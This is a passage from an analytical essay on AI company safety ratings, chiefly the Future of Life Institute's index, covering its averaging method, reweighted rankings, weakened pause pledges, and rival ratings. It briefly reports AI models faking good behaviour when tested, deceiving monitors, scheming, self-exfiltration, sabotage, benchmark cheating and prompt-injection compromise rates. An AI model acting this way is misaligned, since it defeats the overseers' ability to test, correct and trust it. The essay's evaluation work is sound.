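Some reviewers criticized the methods that the leading companies rely on. One objected to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as the main technical strategy because "detection is not prevention". Amodei wants tools by 2027 that can reliably detect most problems in a model. The reviewer replied that some problems would still go undetected, and that studying a model's internals ignores the circumstances in which people use it. The criticism also covered reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.

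One reviewer also criticized alignment, pointing out that the largest harms so far, such as suicides and cyberattacks, arguably happened because models went along with their users too readily. That seems right for those cases, but it doesn't show that alignment matters less for a future system with its own aims.

Detecting a danger doesn't remove it, but it gives people time to act, and I think few people would want companies to do without it. Discovering that a model was deceptive would be very useful to a company that was prepared to stop using it. The value of detection therefore depends on what the company has committed to do next.

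### Three editions of low grades

The grades have been poor since at least July 2025, when no company scored above a D for Existential Safety. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that none of the seven companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe. The press release for that edition, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025), listed control of the systems that companies plan to build among the dangerous gaps. In December the top three companies each received a D and the other five an F.

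Anthropic's and OpenAI's rise to a D+ in 2026 is weak evidence of progress. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, which could move an average by a third of a grade. Anthropic had also abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, which one would expect to lower its grade.

### What tests of dangerous capabilities add

The evidence about what the models can already do is better. Dangerous-capability evaluations belong to the Risk Assessment domain, but they can give early warning of the disasters that Existential Safety is about. Testers give a model tasks that resemble steps towards serious harm, such as finding a software flaw and writing an attack that exploits it. Careful testers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse and give it suitable tools, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the model refused or lacked the tools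 it needed.

The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic released it in April to only a handful of trusted organisations, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, within days of its public release.

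OpenAI also first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Capability tests can evidently change when and to whom a company releases a model. There is no comparable sign that a low grade for Existential Safety has delayed a release.

Hacking ability is also relevant to loss of control. In its survey response, OpenAI told the institute that this ability could remove an obstacle for a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model that reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, so a capability test can trigger precautions even if nobody has seen the model misbehave.

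The testing has large gaps. In July 2025 only three of the seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. In 2026 the best grade for Risk Assessment was a C+, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one reviewer complained that companies don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. No company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute selected. Such a trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, so it comes closer to measuring whether the model makes an attack easier. Almost no company had its evaluations independently reviewed, and OpenAI said external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

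### Why a capability is not a probability

Even a perfect test of capability would not give the chance of a disaster. For a deliberate attack, one can break that chance into four parts:

Chance of disaster = chance that the model is capable × chance that someone then tries × chance that the safeguards then fail × chance that society then fails to contain the damage

A capability test gives information mainly about the first part. Suppose a test shows beyond doubt that a model is capable, so the first probability is 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 1,000 if each of the other three probabilities is 1 in 10, but 1 in 8 if each is 1 in 2. With these invented numbers, two people who accept the same test result could still disagree about the risk by a factor of 125.

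For loss of control, the second part would be the chance that the model itself attempts something its developers don't want. That is even harder to estimate, because a model might behave well whenever it can tell people are testing it. The parts can also affect each other. For example, Mythos could help criminals break into computers, but software companies can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first, which would make the damage easier to contain.

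### Whether anyone can check the grades

Waiting to see whether companies with low grades have more accidents is one way to check a safety grade, but it doesn't work for existential risk. The absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of getting through three years without a disaster. If it were one in a hundred million, survival would be almost certain. Three years without a disaster are likely in both cases, so they barely help to tell the two apart.

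Estimates of the risk vary widely, which makes it hard to say what grade a company deserves. In a comment published with the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Russell said that AI companies' chief executives admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. He wanted proof that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with nuclear reactor requirements.

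The executives' figures may not be annual, so comparing them with Russell's limit needs some care. But a one in ten risk spread evenly over ten years is still about 1% a year, roughly a million times his limit. All these figures are judgements rather than calculations from past disasters, and people who have read the same evidence can judge the risk very differently.

A reader who puts the chance of disaster at one in three may think a D+ far too generous, while one who thinks the chance is negligible may see little point in the domain. Even a tiny chance can justify precautions, though, if the loss is large enough. A panel of sceptics might have applied the standard less strictly, but I doubt they would have disagreed that no company has published a convincing plan, since that finding depends much less on how likely disaster is.

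Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but hasn't published it. Its F may reflect a poor strategy or only a failure to disclose one, and the institute admits that it has difficulty telling the two apart. Rewarding disclosure has some merit, because a secret plan gives outsiders no reason for confidence. But it also lets a company improve its grade by publishing more without becoming safer.

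According to NDTV, Mistral made a different objection, telling AFP that the framework doesn't suit how it develops models. Mistral publishes its weights, so its internal monitoring can do little about what happens after release. But it also can't recall a published model, which makes precautions before release more important. Its objection would be stronger if the company ruled out building systems that match human abilities. In December 2025 the institute invited all companies either to present a credible plan for controlling such systems or to make clear that they did not intend to pursue them.

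### The weakened pledges to pause

Published plans are a poor guide to conduct if companies can withdraw them when they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop if their models became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind | In 2026, to delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors |
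| OpenAI | To release only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Since April 2025, to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, with room to adjust if a rival releases a risky system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | In the first version of its framework, that it "would" put development or release on hold | "May" in the second version, no such commitment in the third |
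| Meta | To stop development at the "Critical" level and not to release at "High" | Since April 2026, to develop or release "with mitigations" |

The changes aren't equally large. OpenAI still promises to halt under certain conditions, while Google DeepMind no longer promises to halt at all. But according to Axios, the reviewers saw a pattern in the changes, which they called "moving the goalposts".

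Anthropic defends its change by saying that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strong precautions by one company alone could be counterproductive. This argument has some merit, because if the most careful company stops, less careful ones may take the lead. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, so outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken its promise. And if every company makes its restraint depend on its rivals, they might all keep going even when all of them would prefer to stop.

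Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all three positions depend on other companies and countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. No company has committed to going first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

Anthropic retreated from its pledge within months of December 2025, yet its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the next edition of the index. One reviewer said that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Meta's grade in the same domain rose from a D+ to a C-. Both companies had published more detailed frameworks, and Anthropic had promised regular outside reviews. The panel seems to have given more weight to the added detail than to the lost commitments,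 though the change of reviewers may also have contributed.

### Why grade preparedness anyway

Regulators assess a reactor's design before it runs and an airliner's before it carries passengers. Waiting for a disaster before judging safety would make even less sense when the disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. If a company says it may soon build systems it could lose control of, it is fair to ask now whether it has a plan.

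Nuclear engineers can estimate risk by combining the failure rates of parts they understand, which AI companies cannot do. If a reactor fault occurs once in a hundred years, and two independent safety systems each fail one time in a thousand, the annual chance that the fault occurs and both systems fail is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a hundred million. Engineers can check figures like these by testing pumps and valves thousands of times, and aviation authorities have decades of accident records.

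No company has comparable failure rates for the controls on a system more capable than its staff. The safeguards on such a system may not be independent either, because a model that could deceive one monitor might well deceive another. If the second safety system in the example always failed along with the first, the annual chance would rise a thousandfold, to one in a hundred thousand. Google DeepMind's two lines of defence could also fail together.

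This is a reason to grade companies on things outsiders can check. Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but it will cover whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Companies could also run drills in which staff plant a misbehaving model and see whether the monitoring catches it. Passing a drill wouldn't prove that the controls would hold against a much more capable system, but a failure would be a clear reason to lower the grade.

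## How six domain grades become one

If a company failed such a drill and its grade for Existential Safety fell from a C to a D, its overall score would fall by only a sixth of a point. It would lose exactly as much if its grade for Governance & Accountability fell from a C to a D over a vague whistleblowing policy. Both results follow from the rule that the Future of Life Institute uses to combine grades. The institute turns each reviewer's letter into a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and then averages twice:

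Domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades for the domain ÷ number of reviewers who graded it

Overall score = (Risk Assessment + Current Harms + Safety Frameworks + Existential Safety + Governance & Accountability + Information Sharing) ÷ 6

### How much each piece of evidence counts

Each domain supplies a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten and however many reviewers graded it. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute doesn't publish how many graded each one. Each reviewer's grade for Existential Safety would make up 1/18 of a company's overall score if three people graded that domain, or 1/42 if all seven did.

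The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. If they counted equally, one in Existential Safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score, one in Current Harms 1/54 and one in Information Sharing 1/60. The social-bias test BBQ is one of five tests within one of the nine Current Harms indicators, so its share would be 1/6 × 1/9 × 1/5, or 1/270. A company's strategy for existential safety would count about 11 times as much as BBQ, and whether the company filled in the institute's survey would count 4.5 times as much as BBQ.

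Adding indicators to a domain doesn't give it more weight. When the institute added incidents and military use to Current Harms in 2026, the domain still supplied one sixth of the total. If all indicators in the domain counted equally, each older indicator's share of the total would have fallen from 1/42 to 1/54. Counting lawsuits over users' deaths would therefore have reduced the weight of bias tests and privacy policies, but not that of safety frameworks, which are graded in another domain.

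The real weights of the indicators are unknown because the reviewers chose them. The institute wanted experts to emphasise what they considered most critical, and it admits that this freedom makes consistency across the panel harder to achieve. The grading sheet invited reviewers to explain their choices but did not require it, and the published results contain only occasional remarks about weighting.

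Suppose a company has excellent benchmark results, worth an A, and a terrible incident record, worth an F. A reviewer who puts three quarters of the weight on benchmarks would give it a B, and one who puts three quarters on incidents would give it a D. Their average is a C, the same grade the company would get if both reviewers thought it mediocre in every respect. Since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that they disagreed about which harms matter.

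Although the domains have equal weights, catastrophic risk counts for more of the score than current harms do. Only one domain is about current harms. Existential Safety, Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks are mainly about severe dangers from advanced systems, and they make up half the score. Three of the ten indicators in Information Sharing also concern such dangers. They cover the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and how openly leaders discuss extreme risks.

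Counting those three equally with the other seven would add another 5 percentage points. On this rough count, catastrophe accounts for 55% of the total and current harms for 17%. One could classify some items differently, such as the virology test in Current Harms, but it would be hard to make the two shares equal.

Some evidence also counts twice. A company that publishes a safety framework gets credit for it in Safety Frameworks and again in Information Sharing, because the Seoul commitments include a promise to publish one. The institute notes this overlap.

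### Recomputing the grades

The institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places but only letter grades for the domains. The averages in this table are calculated from those letters and are not the institute's own figures.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of the letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
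| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
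| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. All nine averages are lower than the published scores, which suggests that the institute rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter.

The index clearly rounds overall grades down. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) with a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7). Rounding also explains most of OpenAI's apparent decline from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026. Its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but a C+ starts at 2.3.

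The letter grades are too coarse to rank companies with close scores. Alibaba is ahead of Z.ai on letters, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the published scores. F is the least precise grade because it covers everything below 0.7, a much wider range than any other letter. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. If all five Fs were zeros, its overall score would be below 0.17, but the institute lists it as 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given Mistral something better than an F in one of those five domains.

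### Good grades that make up for bad ones

In an average, a good score in one domain makes up for a bad one in another, which statisticians call compensation. Anthropic could have scored zero for Existential Safety and still received a C+ overall, because its total would have fallen only to about 2.4.

The same is true of current harms. If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F for Current Harms because of its possible part in the school strike that Krishan wrote about, its overall score would still have been about 2.2, a C. It would have ranked second of the nine companies, behind OpenAI.

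Compensation can also conceal changes over time. All six of Anthropic's domain grades from the Future of Life Institute changed between December 2025 and July 2026. Risk Assessment fell from a B to a C+ and Information Sharing from an A- to a B+, while the other four each rose by a third of a letter. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, going from 2.67 to 2.66.

People who rank countries have dealt with this problem for decades. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote a handbook on such rankings for the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They imagined one country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures of social conditions, and another with 6 on all four. Both average 6, though living in them would be very different. The same arithmetic applies to companies.

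Nardo and colleagues also warned against reading weights as measures of importance. In an average, weights help determine how much of a gain in one thing makes up for a loss in another. Because the institute weights its domains equally, a point gained in Governance & Accountability makes up for a point lost in Existential Safety. On the institute's grading scales, a company could go from vague governance roles (a D) to basic accountability mechanisms (a C) while its basic strategy against catastrophe (a C) weakened to a vague plan (a D), and its overall score would stay the same. Someone could consider the two domains equally important and still think this a terrible trade.

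How far a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another also depends on how strictly the reviewers grade each domain. If a more lenient scale doubled every company's score for Existential Safety, the domain would contribute twice as much to the differences between companies' overall scores, though its weight would still be a sixth.

### What different weights would change

Readers who think one kind of harm matters more can give it more weight and see what happens to the ranking. In this table, the middle column gives half the weight to Current Harms and a tenth to each of the other five domains. The last column does the same for Existential Safety. All figures are again calculated from the published letter grades.

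| Company | Equal weights | Half on Current Harms | Half on Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

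The top three companies keep their order in every column, so people most worried about extinction and people most worried about current harms would agree on who leads. They would disagree about Meta, which has a fairly detailed safety framework but a poor record on current harms. Alibaba and Z.ai both pass it when Current Harms gets half the weight.

Rounding can't explain that result. The published overall scores give each company's total across the six domains, so only the exact Current Harms scores are unknown. Even the least favourable possible scores would leave Alibaba and Z.ai just ahead of Meta. The weight on Current Harms at which Alibaba would overtake Meta is somewhere between 38% and 49%, with the rest divided equally among the other domains. DeepSeek also passes xAI in the middle column, but rounding could explain that.

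Putting half the weight on Existential Safety lowers every score, and Anthropic drops from a C+ to a C, but the ranking doesn't change.

These are only two of many possible sets of weights. Nardo and colleagues recommended that index compilers test how much their results depend on such choices. The institute's account of its methods doesn't mention such a test. Publishing one would take little work and would show readers that the gap between the top three companies and the rest is much more reliable than the order of the companies in the middle.

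### Six Fs in one domain

A domain can affect the ranking only if the companies' scores in it differ. The standard deviation, the typical distance of scores from their average, roughly measures how much each domain separates the nine companies.

| Domain | Companies with an F | Standard deviation of the letter scores |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Safety | 6 | 0.57 |
| Current Harms | 2 | 0.90 |
| Safety Frameworks | 2 | 0.93 |
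| Information Sharing | 0 | 0.95 |
| Risk Assessment | 4 | 1.01 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 1.04 |

Existential Safety separates the companies least because nearly all of them receive the lowest grade, which is known as a floor effect. If the domain is removed and the letter scores for the other five are averaged, no company changes rank, whereas removing Current Harms instead moves xAI from seventh to fifth.

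Removing Existential Safety makes so little difference partly because other domains rank the companies similarly. The letter scores for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. The correlation between Risk Assessment and Current Harms is 0.60. Nine companies are too few for precise figures, but the difference is large. Preparedness for catastrophe still strongly influences the ranking, but mostly through Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

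The floor also weakens the incentive to improve. A company could raise its Existential Safety score from 0 to 0.6 and still get an F. Its overall score would rise by 0.1, but nobody outside the panel would know which domain had improved.

A more lenient scale would separate the bottom six, but it might also suggest that some of them have adequate plans, when the panel found that nobody does. The institute could avoid this problem by keeping its scale and publishing the domain scores to two decimal places. It must already have these numbers, since it uses them to calculate the totals.

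### Rules that punish a weak domain

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from an ordinary average to a geometric mean. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, and for four scores it is the fourth root. A low score pulls down a geometric mean much further than it pulls down an ordinary average. In the example from Nardo and colleagues, the balanced country's geometric mean is still 6, while the unbalanced country's is about 2.1.

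With the July 2026 letter grades, this rule would give Anthropic 2.45, OpenAI 2.05 and Google DeepMind 1.87. The other six companies would get zero, because each has at least one F, which counts as zero and makes the whole product zero. The Human Development Index largely avoids this problem by setting the zero points of its scales very low, such as a life expectancy of 20 years for health.

The companies' exact scores may not be zero, as Mistral's total shows. But if they are just above zero, a geometric mean would be very sensitive to small differences between them. If Meta's exact score for Existential Safety were 0.1, its geometric mean would be about 0.80, and if it were 0.6, about 1.08. An ordinary average would change by only 0.08. Meta's overall grade could therefore depend heavily on whether one or two reviewers chose an F or a D- in the domain with the least evidence.

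A geometric mean would give companies a better incentive, though. A small gain in Anthropic's worst domain, Existential Safety, would raise its overall grade about two and a half times as much as the same gain in its best, Information Sharing. Under the present rule, both gains raise the grade equally.

The strictest option is to use the lowest domain grade as the overall grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Those are their grades for Existential Safety, so the other five domains would have no effect. For example, the millions of sexualised images Grok produced would not affect xAI's overall grade. This rule might suit someone who thinks extinction risk outweighs everything else, but it would be useless to a parent choosing a chatbot.

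A milder option would be to cap each company's overall grade at one full letter above its worst domain grade. In the July edition, this would change only Meta's grade, from a D+ to a D. But if Anthropic's grade for Existential Safety ever fell to an F, its overall grade could be no higher than a D, whereas the present rule would let it keep its C+. The other domains would still have some influence, but the cap would limit how much they could make up for the worst grade.

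### The cheapest way to a better grade

A rise from a D to a D+ in any domain adds 0.05 to the overall score. A company that cares about its grade therefore has a reason to look for the easiest improvement. It can publish a whistleblowing policy or the standing instructions it gives its chatbot within weeks, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system more capable than its developers.

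The Future of Life Institute encourages this way of thinking on its website, where it lists how companies can raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Publicising a whistleblower policy does take modest effort, but some of the other recommendations would take more. The first one for Anthropic is to return to its pledge to pause, and the company could lose its position in the industry by doing so.

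An easy improvement may still be worth making. A whistleblowing policy, for example, might reveal a danger that managers had ignored. But a company could make only the easy changes and then present its higher grade as proof that its products are safe. One of the 2026 reviewers worried about companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. An overall grade makes such claims easier because it doesn't show where the improvement came from.

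### Credit for answering the survey and signing a statement

One indicator in Information Sharing records whether a company completed the institute's own survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the press release for the December edition, called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". The survey does bring out useful information, such as details of whistleblowing policies that Meta and Google DeepMind hadn't published in full. But those answers already count as evidence in the domains they concern. Counting participation separately rewards a company twice, and it means the institute grades companies partly on whether they cooperate with it.

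If the indicators in Information Sharing counted equally, raising a company's survey participation grade from an F to an A would add 0.07 to its overall score. That would have been enough to lift xAI from an F (0.65) to a D-.

It is harder to tell whether answering the survey helped any company in practice. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba to complete it. Meta completed it for the next edition, and its grade for Information Sharing rose from a D- to a D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell from a C to a D. But Z.ai answered both times, and its grade still fell from a C- to a D. The reviewers had also noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a change of leadership, which could equally explain its higher grade.

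Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute argues that endorsement, especially by a company's leaders, publicly commits the company to restraint.

Grading companies on the statement is open to a stronger objection than grading them on the survey, because the grading sheets describe the statement as the institute's own. A company might test its models carefully, disclose everything and still oppose a ban, perhaps because it expects less careful developers to ignore one. A low mark would then reflect the company's disagreement with a campaign. The institute could reply that no company can yet show it would control superintelligence, so refusing to support a ban is a sign of recklessness.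 But that is a position in a policy debate, and it fits poorly in a domain about sharing information.

The indicator seems to have had little effect on the grades. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only chief executive of the nine companies to sign, and Z.ai got a D for Information Sharing. Six Anthropic employees signed but none of its leaders did, and the company got a B+. The indicator may do more harm to the index's credibility, since a company that wants to dismiss a bad grade can point to it. Removing it would probably change little else.

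### Whether the index is unfair to open models

Mistral's complaint that the framework doesn't suit its approach could apply to other companies. NDTV reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also produce open models, which users can download and modify. These three and Mistral hold four of the five lowest places.

Openness directly affects only a few indicators, and it counts in a company's favour on two of them, user privacy and support for outside research. If the indicators counted equally, full marks for protecting its safeguards against fine-tuning would raise Mistral's overall score by at most 0.08, and it would still rank last.

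Most of what Mistral lacks has little to do with openness. It signed the Seoul commitments, for example, but hasn't published the safety framework they require. A company that publishes a model's weights can still publish its rules for testing that model first. Max Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without an answer, so the company also missed a chance to explain which standards would suit it better.

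There is a good argument for putting open and closed models through the same tests. An organisation that hosts an open model may have no other safeguards, so the model's own behaviour matters even more than a closed model's. The AI safety company Gray Swan has launched a tracker that tests both kinds of model on the same 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter said that anyone who hosts an open model themselves wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

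Closed models can also do badly. iAfrica reported rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a test of whether models cheat to get a high score. Knowing whether a company publishes its weights is therefore a poor substitute for testing its models.

### The institute's defence

The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and that reputational pressure can offset this. A single grade probably adds to that pressure, because a journalist can put it in a headline and an executive can compare it with a rival's. The institute gives existential risk its own domain because the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover strategies for it.

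These are good reasons to publish a grade and to include existential risk in it, but they don't justify giving each domain a sixth of the weight. The best argument for equal weights is that they are simple and anyone can check them. Unequal weights would force the institute to say exactly how much safety in one area makes up for danger in another, and readers would disagree about that at least as much as about equal weights. But some other ratings do publish unequal weights, and equal weights also imply a tradeoff between areas, even if the institute never defends it.

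The institute prints the six domain letter grades beside the overall grade, so readers who dislike its weights can apply their own. This is probably its strongest answer to critics of the average. The answer would be stronger if the institute also published the exact domain scores, along with the highest and lowest grades that reviewers gave in each domain so that readers could see where the panel disagreed. It could do both without naming any reviewer.

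## How other ratings divide the ground

Readers can reweight the Future of Life Institute's six domains but cannot reweight the judgements within each one. Several other projects avoid part of the weighing problem by rating only one kind of harm or conduct, and some of them publish every weight. A company's standing can depend heavily on what a project leaves out. In July 2025, one rating put Meta third, ahead of Google DeepMind, while another gave Meta 5%.

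### Two ratings of preparation for catastrophe

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria and published a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the principle, and 100% if the company has put the principle into practice in an exemplary way.

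| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Score for copying the best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a limit on acceptable risk, and measurable signs that the company is near it | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they still work | 21% | 54% |
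| Risk governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, which is exactly the average of the four figures in the last column, so the dimensions seem to count equally. A company can therefore make up for having no clear limit on risk by improving its governance. Governance is also where it would gain most from copying its rivals.

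Every company scored below 25% for setting a limit on risk, and most scored close to zero for searching for risks that nobody had listed yet. On loss of control, the companies typically described research they might do instead of safeguards they would use.

These scores look much harsher than the Future of Life Institute's. In December 2025, the month of SaferAI's paper, the institute's panel gave Anthropic a C+ for Safety Frameworks. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two ratings use different standards of comparison. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and anyone who reads 34% as a failing exam grade will probably misunderstand it.

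The detailed weights let readers see how much each judgement counts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) included a table with the same structure in its July 2025 edition. In that table, covering the risks already known from research makes up 25% × 40% × 50%, or 5%, of the total. Having the right in-house experts to search for unknown risks makes up 25% × 20% × 70% × 30%, or about 1%. A reader who worries mostly about unknown risks could object to those numbers, which would be impossible if reviewers kept the weights to themselves.

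SaferAI's main limitation is that it scores documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not do what their frameworks say, and they score whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. But these documents are gaining legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, and so hard to violate, whereas SaferAI's criteria reward precise ones.

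AI Lab Watch (2025) focuses more on what companies do. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, says he is worried about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he chose its seven categories accordingly. The scores below are from 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
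| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% |

Microsoft and xAI each scored 3% overall, and DeepSeek scored 1%.

Scheming means that a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman gives scheming prevention the second-largest weight, but all seven companies scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it can separate two companies' overall scores by at most 1.3 points (6 × 0.21). Safety research has a smaller weight, but its scores range from 0% to 68%, so it can separate overall scores by up to 9.5 points. Scheming prevention shows the same floor effect as the Future of Life Institute's Existential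 Safety domain.

Stein-Perlman calls his weights "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the current version, he wrote that he didn't feel great about the scores and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, but still thought the numbers were much better than nothing. That defence seems fair, because readers who distrust the total can click on any cell to see the details behind it.

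Neither rating has a category for current harms. AI Lab Watch's "misuse prevention" category covers only catastrophic misuse. This narrow scope gives the total a fairly clear meaning. A minister worried about losing control of a future model would learn more from a score of 27% for preparedness than from a C+ grade that also reflects privacy settings.

### Ratings of rights and of chatbots' answers

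The Global Index on Responsible AI starts from human rights and grades countries instead of companies. According to IDRC, the Canadian development research centre that helped fund it, responsible AI here means AI designed, used and governed in ways that respect and protect all human rights. The first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), graded countries on human rights, governance and capacities. It considered official frameworks, government action and the work of groups outside government.

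The 2026 second edition covers 135 countries and territories. The average score is about 35 out of 100, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. A country can rank well without a high score, as Jordan did when it came 49th with 40.46 points (Jordan News, *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*).

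Where a framework was in force, the researchers found evidence that governments had carried it out in only 55% of cases. The figure was 45% in poorer countries, which the index groups as the Global South. Those countries had raised the average number of topics their frameworks covered from 2.5 to 4.7, so they seem to be writing policies faster than they apply them. SaferAI scores only the documents, whereas this index also covers whether policies are carried out.

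Nigeria ranked 38th and first in Africa. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* credits the country's work on AI literacy and children's rights. A government could probably do well through such work without any plan for an AI system that escapes human control. The index also grades governments' efforts rather than the harm their citizens suffer, much of which may come from products made abroad. One contributor to the 2024 report, who had built an index himself, compared all such methods to a sausage factory.

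AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chat systems themselves, using prompts in twelve hazard categories. These include violent crime, hate, defamation, suicide and weapons capable of mass killing (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Most of the categories cover current harms, but the weapons category also concerns catastrophe.

Other AI models judge the replies. Each system gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard, based on the percentage of its replies that break the rules. MLCommons has written more than 24,000 prompts per language. It publishes half for practice and keeps the other half for the official test, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass.

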